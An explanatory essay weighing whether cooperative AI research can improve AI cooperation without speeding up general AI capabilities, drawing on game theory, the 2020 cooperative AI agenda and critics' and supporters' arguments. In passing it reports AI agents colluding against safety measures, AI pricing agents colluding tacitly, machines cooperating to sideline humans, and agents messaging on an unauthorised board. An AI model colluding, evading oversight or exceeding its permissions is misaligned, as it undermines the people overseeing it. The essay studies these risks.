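# Can cooperative AI capabilities be advanced separately from general AI capabilities?

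## What does it mean to advance cooperative capabilities separately?

Cooperative AI is a field of research that tries to make AI systems, and the people who use them, better at finding and keeping arrangements that benefit everyone involved. Its programme goes back to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo. According to a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe worked at the time, the paper led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, which makes grants in the field.

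A system that cooperates well has to predict other agents, talk to them and plan around them. Because these skills have many other uses, it may be impossible to make AI better at cooperating without making it better at nearly everything. Whether that is so depends a good deal on what "cooperative" and "separately" mean.

### Cooperation problems

A cooperation problem is a situation in which the parties could all do better under some arrangement that they cannot easily reach or keep. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

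| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row defects whatever Column does. Column faces the same payoffs and also defects, so each earns 1 when both could have earned 3. Neither has made a mistake, and more information would not help, since both already know all the payoffs. A promise to cooperate is worth little if the player who made it still does better by breaking it.

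A conditional commitment does help, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column then chooses between 3 (both cooperate) and 1 (both defect), and takes the 3. The payoffs in the table stay the same, but the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are no longer possible.

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict (each would like to be the lone defector). Chess gives its two players nothing to cooperate about. Mixed motives are also why cooperative AI differs from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what the people behind it want. *Cooperative AI*, a forum post by a member of the Foundation's staff, describes two groups, each with its own well-aligned system. Both systems can choose rationally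 on behalf of their groups and still produce a result that is worse for both groups than another they could have reached.

### The four groups of capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the capabilities that help with such problems into four groups. *Understanding* covers predicting the consequences of actions, the behaviour of other agents, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. In their example, two researchers are choosing between two problems to work on. One prefers a particular problem and would like her colleague to join her, while he only wants them to work on the same one. If he does not know her preference, he may pick the other problem, leaving both worse off.

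*Communication* would solve that case with a single message, provided the two share enough background to understand each other. It gets harder as their interests diverge, because each side then has reason to mislead the other and to doubt what it is told. Sometimes a costly signal is believed when plain talk is not. The textbook example is a good grade in a hard course, which a weak student would struggle to fake.

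*Commitment* is the ability to make promises or threats that others believe. Agents can commit through, for example, contracts, a reputation they want to keep, delegation to a trusted third party, or hardware that will carry out an instruction even if its owner later objects.

*Institutions* are the surrounding rules, from informal conventions and norms to legal systems. They often work by changing the game. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the players expect another with probability *p*, and each follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good". Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in expectation. A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is therefore worth at least as much whenever *p* is one half or more. The players need to expect future rounds and know the rule,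 but they don't need to be any cleverer than before.

Most of these capabilities are mental skills of individual agents, but the 2020 agenda also includes properties of hardware and institutions. This matters for separability because some gains in cooperation require a more capable model, while others come from the setting in which the model acts.

### Capability, disposition and spillover

A cooperative capability is an ability that helps solve cooperation problems. A cooperative disposition is a system's tendency to cooperate when it could do otherwise. The Foundation calls dispositions propensities, and its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives spite, vengefulness and attachment to a certain idea of fairness as examples of traits that affect cooperation. Either can exist without the other. A system may understand how both players could get 3 and still defect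 in the hope of getting 5. Another may cooperate every time without understanding the game, and a partner who notices will defect every round, getting 5 each time and leaving it with nothing. The Foundation therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism and asks for dispositions that resist exploitation.

More reasoning ability can reduce cooperation. If two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, each can work out that both will defect in the tenth, because there are no later rounds in which cooperating could pay off. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues note that players who cannot follow this reasoning all the way back may keep cooperating. They also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

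The boundary between capability and disposition is not always clear. One commenter on the forum post gives the example of being good at building trust, which is a skill but also a matter of character, and which may make an agent worse at lying. Still, the distinction matters in practice. The 2020 agenda takes agents' basic preferences as given and leaves changing them largely to alignment research, whereas the Foundation now ranks work on propensities as a high priority. "Making AI more cooperative" can therefore mean teaching a model something new or changing what it tends to do with skills it already has, and the two may have different side effects.

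Research on cooperation can have the side effect of improving general capabilities, which are abilities that raise performance across many unrelated tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) include reasoning, planning and optimization among these in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging how research affects the risk of an AI catastrophe. They warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and they want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability caused by research aimed at something else, which this report calls capabilities spillover. If a team trains a language model to bargain and the model also becomes better at mathematics, the improvement in mathematics is spillover. It would also be spillover if the team's published method helped someone else build a model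 that is better at mathematics.

### Differential progress

Spillover is a worry only for someone who cares about the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) is the best-known statement of that concern. Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because some people would get around a ban, but that people have some power over how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines themselves. He considered a development neutral for security if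 it helps attack and defence equally, except when it happens in countries one regards as responsible.

The wider term is differential progress, which means speeding up protective or beneficial work relative to dangerous work. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022, with Dafoe among the co-authors) applied the idea to innovation policy. Its model case is low-emission technologies, where the timing of one technology relative to another limits the damage. The *Back-fire Risks* unit of the Foundation's introductory course uses the example of cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends partly on which spreads first.

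The idea does not specify which technologies are dangerous. In a 2002 essay, Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening, because its dangers will have to be faced eventually and it could help with many other risks. The objection to cooperative AI rests on the opposite judgement, that faster general progress in AI is on balance bad, at least for now. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's view has much less reason to worry about spillover into general capabilities.

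### Separate from what?

People who ask for differential progress in cooperative AI may have either of two separations in mind, and the two are easily confused.

One meaning is advancing cooperative skill without also advancing coercive or deceptive skill. A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how close these skills can be. Suppose the game repeats indefinitely and Row makes a binding commitment: "I will defect in every second round and cooperate in the others, as long as you always cooperate. If you ever defect, I will defect for good." If Column gives in, it alternates between 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5 per round. If it refuses, it soon earns 1 per round. A patient Column therefore gives in, and Row averages 4. Commitment, which helped both players earlier, now lets Row extort Column, and their joint earnings fall from 6 per round to 5.5.

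The Foundation usually means this kind of separation. In its mission statement, it calls for progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to "dual-use" capabilities, such as those that also serve deception, manipulation or disempowering others. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin defended the same aim in a 2022 seminar in the Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series, and presented early work on how to measure it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark derived from the board game Diplomacy, is meant to make skilled play depend more on abilities that promote cooperation among all players than on other abilities, such as betraying an ally or colluding against a third party. The Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research on how far, if at all, such differential development is possible.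 The Foundation is also funding a project at Uppsala University in 2025 and 2026 on measuring the coercive capabilities of AI systems, some of which are also essential to cooperation.

Advancing cooperative AI separately from general AI means separating cooperative skill from general ability. This is different from separating cooperation from coercion, and a method can achieve one without the other. A cryptographic device that lets two programs bind themselves to an agreement may make threats as credible as promises, but it does not make the programs better at coding or planning. A training method that makes a model much better at working out what a user wants from a vague request may be of little use to an extortionist, but it would make the model more useful for almost any job, and a developer would want it for that reason alone.

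Evidence about whether work on cooperation also improves coercion does not show whether it improves general ability. A benchmark could give no advantage to betrayal and still reward long-range planning as heavily as any other strategy game. The two questions are easy to confuse because general reasoning helps a deceiver as much as anyone else, and a broad reading of "dual-use" includes general ability.

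### A matter of degree

A line of work advances cooperative capabilities separately to the extent that it improves cooperation with little spillover into general capabilities. Requiring zero spillover would be too strict, because hardly any useful work on AI can guarantee it. The useful measure is how much general capability increases with each unit of cooperative gain.

Suppose a project raises a model's score on a bargaining test by 10 points and its score on a broad reasoning test by 1, a rate of 0.1 points of general gain per point of cooperative gain. Suppose also that building a larger model raises both scores by 10, a rate of 1. The project then adds a tenth as much general capability as building a larger model does, for the same cooperative gain. A project that raised both scores by 10 would also improve cooperation, but no more selectively than ordinary AI development does, so a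 funder who wanted differential progress would have no reason to prefer it. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so these rates are useful only for comparing projects on the same pair of tests, and they depend heavily on which tests are chosen.

The other half of the question is what would have happened without the project. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks of any research area, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?", so that it can fund work where its money makes a difference. The same question applies to spillover. If a large AI company would have found the same training method three months later, the project has brought the gain in general capability forward by three months, which is a much smaller effect than creating it.

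This discount applies to the benefits as well. If the company would also have produced the cooperative gain three months later, the project has only brought it forward by three months. A project with large spillover before the discount can therefore still be worth funding, if the general gain was coming anyway and the cooperative gain was not. A project with little spillover can be a poor choice if others were about to produce the cooperative gain and nobody else would have produced the small general gain.

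## Why do critics say cooperation research mostly advances general AI?

A cooperation project is a poor choice if its spillover is large and its cooperative gain was coming anyway. Critics suspect that much cooperative AI research fits this description. They usually make the point in a sentence or two, but the full argument has several steps:

1. Cooperative skills consist largely of general skills, such as prediction, language and planning.
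2. Methods that train an AI system to cooperate therefore improve its general skills too.
3. Commercial developers adopt those methods, so the gains reach the most capable systems.
4. For each unit of general progress, the research improves cooperation no more than ordinary AI development does.
5. So promoting cooperation research speeds up AI as a whole and leaves the balance between cooperation and general ability unchanged.

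The conclusion depends on step 4, which critics often leave unstated. Suppose ordinary development raises a model's general ability by 10 points a year, and each point adds one point of bargaining skill. A cooperation project adds 2 points of general ability and, through them, 2 points of bargaining skill. Ordinary development would have brought the model to the same level about ten weeks later. The project therefore gives people AI that bargains better a little sooner, along with every other consequence of more capable AI.

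Now suppose the project adds the same 2 points of general ability but 5 points of bargaining skill. The model still arrives ten weeks early, but it bargains 3 points better than an equally capable model would have without the project. A funder might accept losing ten weeks in exchange for the better bargaining.

### What is general in each group of capabilities

Whether cooperative skills really are general skills depends on which of the four groups one looks at: understanding, communication, commitment or institutions.

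Understanding is the most general of the cooperative capabilities. It begins with predicting the consequences of one's own actions, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as the core of single-agent reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). An agent acting alone needs this just as much. Predicting other agents is a further skill, but it isn't always separate from planning. Dafoe and colleagues argue that moving to a new cooperative arrangement often takes a deeper, more theoretical understanding than maintaining an old one, because the parties have no experience of the new arrangement and must first imagine it.

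The best candidate for a purely social skill is reasoning about nested beliefs, such as what Row thinks Column thinks Row will do. It helps in negotiation and probably in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, but has no obvious use in writing a sorting program. Even this skill overlaps with working out what a user wants, which helps in almost any job.

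On communication, critics can cite the 2020 agenda itself. Dafoe and colleagues wrote that the greatest challenge might be building common ground between people and machines, the shared background that makes messages intelligible, and that building a useful chatbot depends on this ability. Chatbots have since become one of the AI industry's main products. The agenda also covers teaching and being taught. An agent that learns well from others can pick up skills faster and do better on tasks it has never seen, which any developer would want.

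Other improvements in communication do not make anyone more intelligent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages between Moscow and Washington could take more than 12 hours to process. The two governments installed a hotline afterwards, which sped up their messages but did not improve anyone's judgement. Dafoe and colleagues also discuss cryptographic methods that let researchers analyse patients' health data while keeping the records private.

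Commitment depends much less on general ability. One of the agenda's examples is a compact among US states, each of which promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough others have promised the same. The states need a rule and a way to check whether the condition holds. Software that enforces contracts and hardware that makes sensor recordings tamper-proof can serve the same purpose for AI agents.

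Conditional commitments depend on general ability when the condition is hard to check. A simple program can verify "pay if the goods arrive by Friday", but verifying "pay if the other side negotiated in good faith" requires judgment, and improving that judgment means building a more capable system.

Work on institutions is split in a similar way. Some file-sharing networks give less service to users who do not share files, which makes sharing worthwhile even if users have learned nothing new. Reputation scores and voting rules also change the setting in which people act. But an agent needs considerable general learning ability to recognise an unfamiliar group's norms and apply them in new circumstances, and a system that designs new institutions by machine learning may need it too.

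The critics' first step is mostly right about understanding and communication but much weaker for commitment and institutions. How much this weakens the objection depends on which problems are important and which ones researchers work on. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. If he is right, the critics' point is weakest for the most valuable work. But Dafoe and colleagues also say they are especially impressed by deep learning and reinforcement learning, and they call for training environments in which agents can learn cooperative skills. If the field follows that lead, much of its work will be on problems where the critics' point is strongest.

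### The critics' own versions

None of the best-known critics makes the whole argument, and some of them support the field. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) assess how much progress in various research areas would also advance general capabilities. They give cooperative AI their highest mark for importance and neglectedness, and their lowest for tractability. They define the field as making agents better at games in which everyone can gain, "subject to capabilities externalities constraints".

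Hendrycks and Woodside warn that some research strategies could make agents better at cooperative games simply by making them better at games in general. If agents' scores rise as they train on a cooperative game, they may only have become stronger players. Hendrycks and Woodside expect this spillover to be easier to avoid with "less naive" strategies, such as giving models an intrinsic disposition to cooperate. They offer no experiment to support either judgement.

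Hendrycks and Woodside also doubt that general progress will produce cooperation by itself. They write that agents that plan over very long periods may have more reason to cooperate, but that powerful humans often prefer to dominate. This counts against the claim that cooperation research leaves the balance unchanged. If cooperation doesn't come automatically with ability, research that produces it changes the balance even if it also advances general capabilities somewhat. Hendrycks and Woodside are better read as objecting to how the research is done. In their entry on using AI to improve political decisions, they say that people should discourage work in any emerging safety area if it appears to feed into general capabilities.

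Andrew Critch was harsher about multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn while interacting with one another. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), he scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, and gave this one 2 out of 10. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

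His main reason was that the research would most likely be used to help companies deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines, which might pose risks to society. He saw the most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive tasks, since these could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But he warned that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude humans, who might gradually lose their influence and perhaps be replaced by machines that cooperate better and faster.

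Critch also scored how neglected each area was. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 5 out of 10 for 2015, 4 for 2020 and a forecast of 0 for 2030. He expected it to become more popular because it is a source of curricula, meaning sequences of training tasks that suit the learner's level. An agent that plays against others who are also learning always has a fresh challenge. This is close to the critics' claim that methods for training cooperation improve general skills, but Critch used it to explain why the area would attract plenty of people without help, not to explain the score of 2.

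He applied similar reasoning to alignment, arguing that progress there hastens the release of powerful AI systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties governing them. He therefore worried about how fast AI is deployed as well as how fast its capabilities grow, and about safety research well beyond cooperative AI. He rated some other work that bears on cooperation much higher than research that trains agents to interact. He gave 7 out of 10 to computational social choice, which studies algorithms for making group decisions from individual preferences. He gave 8 to research that makes AI systems interpretable, partly because institutions that can see into each other's systems may find it easier to cooperate.

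Some more recent papers raise this concern about safety research in general. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the possibility that safety work will advance the frontier of harmful capabilities as a reason rival states may hesitate to work together, and as a possible reason for a single state to avoid certain projects on its own. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) uses the label "Safety-Capability Entanglement" for two problems: some safety measures may involve advancing capabilities, and some may require advanced capabilities to implement. Cooperative AI shares both problems with other safety work, but critics single it out because they claim that the abilities it studies are themselves made up of general skills.

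### What the 2020 agenda left out

Dafoe and colleagues did consider how their own programme might do harm, and they listed three kinds of downside.

Cooperation can hurt people outside the cooperating group, as when cryptocurrencies and dark-web reputation systems help criminals deal with one another. It can also undermine useful competition. For example, firms that use AI to set prices might collude without explicitly communicating.

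Research on cooperation may also improve coercive skill. An agent that has learned what makes a message look honest can lie more convincingly.

Cooperation also often depends on coercion and competition, so it is hard to develop cooperative capabilities without developing coercive and competitive ones. A contract, for example, helps two parties cooperate partly because each agrees to be punished if it breaks the terms.

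The downsides that Dafoe and colleagues listed all concern what agents might do with cooperative or coercive skill. They did not list the possibility that the research would speed up AI, and their main reassurance about coercion doesn't cover it. They argued that when everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as chess players who all train equally hard keep roughly the same ranking, while gains in cooperative skill add up. That reassurance doesn't extend to general capability, because if every company's models improve at once, the companies may stay level with one another, but the people who have to make those models safe still have less time.

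They came close to the critics, though, on competition between groups, which they called one of the greatest drivers of cooperative ability because it gives learners a smooth, motivating and scalable curriculum. Putting agents under strong competitive pressure from other groups may therefore be a good way to teach cooperation. They conceded that it may then be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercion and competition.

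They did not extend this to general ability, but doing so is easy. If a team of agents has to outplan a rival team to learn teamwork, its members will probably learn some planning, and a developer may find the planning more useful than the teamwork.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is more cautious in its introductory course. It teaches that essentially all capabilities for influencing others can contribute to harm as well as safety, including the ability to punish, which helps uphold social norms. A misaligned system with such abilities would be much more dangerous than one without them. The Foundation says the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". It says the usual practice is to weigh the risks whenever researchers choose a direction or decide whether to publish. This concern is more about particular dangerous abilities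 than about the overall pace of AI.

### What evidence would break the argument

Researchers can test whether a particular method of training for cooperation also improves general ability. They could train one copy of a model on cooperative tasks and another for just as long on unrelated material, then test both on subjects neither was trained on, such as mathematics and coding. If the first copy cooperates better and the general scores match, the method has no measurable effect on general ability, and the critics' objection does not apply to it. Testing a small model in a toy game would provide little evidence, since developers care about gains at the scale at which they work.

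The history of game research gives the critics only weak support. Poker researchers developed an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization, which improves a player by tracking how much better its other choices would have done. Others later used it to improve performance in mixed-motive games. The method therefore transferred from games of conflict to games of partial cooperation, but this is little evidence that it would help with mathematics or coding.

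In their entry on moral decision-making, Hendrycks and Woodside point out that training models on people's preferences about everyday tasks has obvious externalities for general capabilities, because people prefer smarter models. A negotiating assistant trained on its users' ratings will have the same problem, because users will reward it for arithmetic and good drafting as well as for finding deals that suit both sides.

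The claim that the balance between cooperative and general capabilities stays the same needs a different test, which compares the trained model with other models of equal general ability. If it cooperates better than they do, the research has changed the balance, even if it also improved general ability.

In his *Alignment Newsletter*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own views, found multi-agent reinforcement learning a plausible but not obvious route to cooperative AI. He suggested that it might be better to train a large language model first and then adjust it to be cooperative, using human judgements. General ability would then come from the initial training, which companies carry out anyway, and cooperation researchers would contribute only the last step. The critics could therefore be right that cooperative skill depends on general skill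 but wrong that cooperation research speeds up AI.

Whether commercial developers use the results is also a factual question. The critics' case would be much weaker if companies ignored the published methods or already had better ones. If companies do adopt a method, the effect depends on what it improves. A funder should want every company to adopt a method that only makes agents better at keeping agreements.

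These tests might not rule out Critch's worry about deployment. Suppose a company holds back a product because its agents keep getting in each other's way. A cooperation project solves the problem without making any agent better at anything else, and the company can now release ten thousand of them. The project has brought powerful AI into the economy sooner, but no test of general ability would detect that effect.

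## How have supporters of cooperative AI research answered?

Critics seldom state the spillover argument in full, and supporters of cooperative AI have seldom answered it directly. People in the field have mostly replied that others will develop the same skills anyway, that funders can pick projects that favour cooperation, or that broad gains in cooperation do more good than harm. Another reply, that avoiding all spillover would be a mistake, comes from a wider argument about AI safety research.

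### Others will develop the skills anyway

A member of the Foundation's staff, who came to the field from a course on AI safety, wrote in the 2024 forum post *Cooperative AI* that the capabilities in the 2020 agenda had at first sounded dangerous, since they also help with deception and extortion. The staff member still thinks so, but adds that these capabilities "are being developed outside of cooperative AI". On this view, the field exists more to study the capabilities as they emerge and steer them towards good uses than to advance them. A commenter worried that more cooperative AI systems might collude against safety measures that would otherwise work. The staff member replied that detecting and preventing collusion was already a priority in the Foundation's call for grants.

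Events have mostly borne out the claim about development. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, found that groups of interacting advanced agents were still fairly rare, and that developers built and tested their systems in isolation. But they expected such groups to become common, because agents that act and adapt on their own have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person. Some agents were already trading million-dollar assets. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Companies evidently have reason to build agents that can work together even without cooperative AI grants.

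Companies probably have more reason to improve cooperation among their own agents than with other firms' agents, though. A company that runs a thousand agents on its own project wants them to divide the work and share what they learn. These agents share a goal, and Hammond and colleagues call a failure between them "miscoordination". They reserve "conflict" for failures between agents with different goals, such as two purchasing agents that work for rival firms. A company has some reason to improve its agents there too, but mainly so that they win good terms for it. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues expected much research to concentrate on problems of pure common interest, and wanted more work on mixed motives to complement it. If they were right, the "anyway" reply is a good reason for the field to leave teamwork among a single company's agents to the companies.

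The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Cooperative AI Foundation's own funding policy. According to its mission statement, the Foundation gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that would have been unlikely without its support. If a grant pays for work that nobody else would have done, the funder can't excuse the resulting general progress by saying that others would have caused it. The two positions are consistent only when the general gain would have happened without the grant but the cooperative gain would not. A grant for a way of training bargaining agents that also improves their planning might meet this condition, if many companies were working on planning and nobody else was working on that kind of bargaining.

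*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, strongly criticises this kind of reasoning. It focuses on Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF did little for companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would almost certainly have developed it as it became more important.

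Conjecture's staff replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so those who do shouldn't assume that an idea obvious to them is obvious to everyone. They also argued that early gains compound, and that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did.

The point about compounding depends on how AI capability grows. Suppose general capability doubles every year and a discovery raises today's level by 3%. Ordinary growth takes about 16 days to add 3%, so every later milestone arrives about 16 days early, whether it was one year away or ten, even though the absolute lead in capability keeps growing. The result is different if growth speeds up as AI improves, which could happen once AI systems do much of the research. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, the same discovery shortens the time to any milestone far above the present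 level by about 3%, or about three and a half months for a milestone ten years away.

The history of RLHF shows how hard it is to settle what would have happened anyway. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The commenter gave RLHF most of the credit, arguing that it was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. If Christiano is right about imitation, a slightly worse ChatGPT could have had much the same effect without RLHF. Neither measured RLHF's contribution, and there would be even less evidence for a less famous method.

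The argument that companies would make these gains anyway also depends on them continuing at full speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines signed a letter in 2026 asking for government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. If such an effort succeeded, companies would hold back some general gains they could otherwise make. A cooperation project that published one of those gains would then speed up AI more than it would today.

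### Funders can choose projects that favour cooperation

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued in a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (10 March 2022), that the Foundation should be selective and concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare. They pointed out that skills which make an agent strong among other agents can reduce welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. They added that nobody can know whether progress is differential without a rigorous definition and a way to measure it.

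The Foundation's mission statement, like Clifton and Martin's summary of their seminar, is mainly about harmful uses. The statement mentions general intelligence once, in a remark that the gap between an AI system's goals and people's goals becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more generally intelligent. The Foundation uses this remark only as an example of how a capable system might do harm, and doesn't raise a worry about speeding up general progress.

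Selecting against harmful uses sometimes also reduces spillover into general capabilities, but only by coincidence. Dafoe and colleagues suggested some capabilities that might help cooperation more than coercion, such as making multilateral commitments like contracts instead of unilateral ones. A contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, so it is poorly suited to making threats. A better contract system also doesn't make any agent more intelligent, so developing one should cause little spillover.

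Another of their suggestions was skill at "cheap talk", meaning messages that use no resources to send and don't bind anyone. They reasoned that an agent can ignore such messages if listening doesn't help it, which limits the harm a manipulator can do. But for a language model, getting better at cheap talk means getting better at explaining, persuading and answering questions, which are the abilities that companies sell. A funder worried about the pace of AI would probably reject such a project, though it might pass a screen for harmful uses alone.

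The Foundation could close this gap by interpreting "dual-use" broadly enough to include general capabilities. But applying that interpretation strictly would exclude much of the research on understanding and communication, two of the four groups in the 2020 agenda, while applying it loosely would still allow spillover into general capabilities. The Foundation would have to decide how much gain in general capabilities it will accept for a given gain in cooperation, and its mission statement gives no figure.

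How a project teaches a skill matters as well as which skill it teaches. One commenter on *Cooperative AI* wondered whether AI systems should practise on a curriculum of peaceful bargaining, or whether a "bargaining manual" describing the strategies would be enough. A manual would be of little use outside bargaining, but it would help only a model that could already follow it, so the cooperation researchers would be relying on general ability that others had developed.

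### Broad gains in cooperation are good on balance

Dafoe and colleagues proposed that large increases in cooperative competence tend to improve overall welfare when many parties share in them. They called this the *Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial* and offered two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for it.

Supporters argued first that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while the harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. If enough people gain the skill, the direct benefits should usually outweigh the indirect harm. They admitted that this depends on the social setting and called it an important open question.

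These supporters also argued that coercive gains cancel out while cooperative gains add up. They thought the cancelling out works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive coercion they relied on deterrence, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards one another.

The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have generally done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, as when single cells gave way to multicellular organisms and tribes to cities and states. This is weaker evidence about welfare than it looks, because a large, cohesive state may outdo its neighbours by being better at war.

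Even if all three arguments succeed, they are about what happens when many parties become better at cooperating, while the spillover objection is about the side effects of the research that gets them there. General capability gains also don't meet the hypothesis's main condition, because they don't spread evenly. A published training method is open to everyone, but a company with huge data centres can do far more with it than a university or a small country. The transitions in the historical argument mostly took centuries or much longer, so they don't show whether people can adapt if powerful AI arrives sooner.

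A supporter could turn the hypothesis into an answer by connecting it to the pace of AI. Slowing down is a cooperation problem because each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but falls behind by slowing down alone. Suppose a cooperation project brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks through spillover, but also makes governments and companies more likely to agree on a one-year delay. If all weeks are equally valuable, the project breaks even when it raises the chance of that agreement by about four percentage points.

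The calculation works only if the project helps the people who would negotiate the delay. Tools for verifying an agreement between states might help them, but an agent that is good at negotiating the price of office supplies probably wouldn't, even if many people used it.

### Avoiding all spillover costs too much

The most direct defence of accepting some spillover appeared in early 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the journalist Connie Loizos that progress on capabilities had helped make AI systems safer, and vice versa. A commenter who had done early work on human feedback disagreed that making AI more capable sooner makes it safer. But the commenter also thought that avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to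 safety in return for small delays.

A second commenter wanted a stricter rule. This commenter agreed that the goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but thought that researchers who aimed at the balance directly would fool themselves, because they face uncertainty, competition and strong incentives to make models more powerful. The commenter argued that they should instead aim for as little spillover into general capabilities as possible and measure whether they have achieved it. The commenter's example was work on making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, which made them slightly worse at ordinary recognition and so can hardly have advanced general capabilities. The commenter added that if such work ever became the best way to improve ordinary recognition, companies would rush to do it and safety researchers should move on.

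The first commenter gave a numerical example. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and an equally costly project produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first project is better on spillover per unit of safety, because it has none. But if *X* is the harm done by one unit of capabilities, measured in units of safety, the projects are worth 1 and 10 − *X*, so the second is better whenever *X* is less than 9. A project with a low rate of spillover may therefore still be a poor choice, because it may produce very little safety.

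The same commenter estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. By the same estimate, adding a tenth more people to capabilities work would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have limited computing power. Over ten years, a 1% increase in speed brings the end point forward by about five weeks. The estimate also bears on Conjecture's point about adding up, because it covers all safety researchers, and only some of them work on cooperative AI.

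The commenter said these figures were rough guesses, and an average can hide rare, valuable ideas. Another participant thought that safety researchers produce an unusually large share of the field's best ideas, and named human feedback as the prime example. The first commenter replied that researchers habitually overrate clever ideas compared with spending more on bigger models. On that view, the safety-minded people who sped up AI most were those who built GPT-3, and they did so deliberately, not as a by-product of safety work.

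The disagreement was partly about definitions. The first commenter said that making AI systems honest has large commercial effects, because confident falsehoods keep companies from using them. The second replied that making a product more valuable is different from making it generally more capable, and that only general capability counts. The second commenter is right by the definition of spillover used here. But someone who shares Critch's worry about large numbers of interacting machines will also care about commercial value, because an agent that reliably keeps its agreements is easier to sell, even if it is no better at mathematics.

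Conjecture's staff would put the burden of proof on anyone who accepts spillover. They argue that capabilities work brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find plausible excuses for it faster than good objections. They add that a single group can go ahead without anyone else's consent. They therefore want an overwhelming case, whereas the first commenter wanted an estimate of harms and benefits. Their rule would prevent some self-deception, but it would also block projects whose benefits are probably large and whose spillover is probably small, because the case for them is rarely overwhelming.

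None of these people was discussing cooperative AI specifically, and their arguments apply to it only if cooperation research produces large benefits. Christiano himself warned against vaguely associating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment, and thought that alignment research should address real alignment problems. The equivalent mistake in cooperative AI would be to treat any improvement in multi-agent training as progress on cooperation, and then to excuse its spillover because cooperation is important.

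### What the replies leave open

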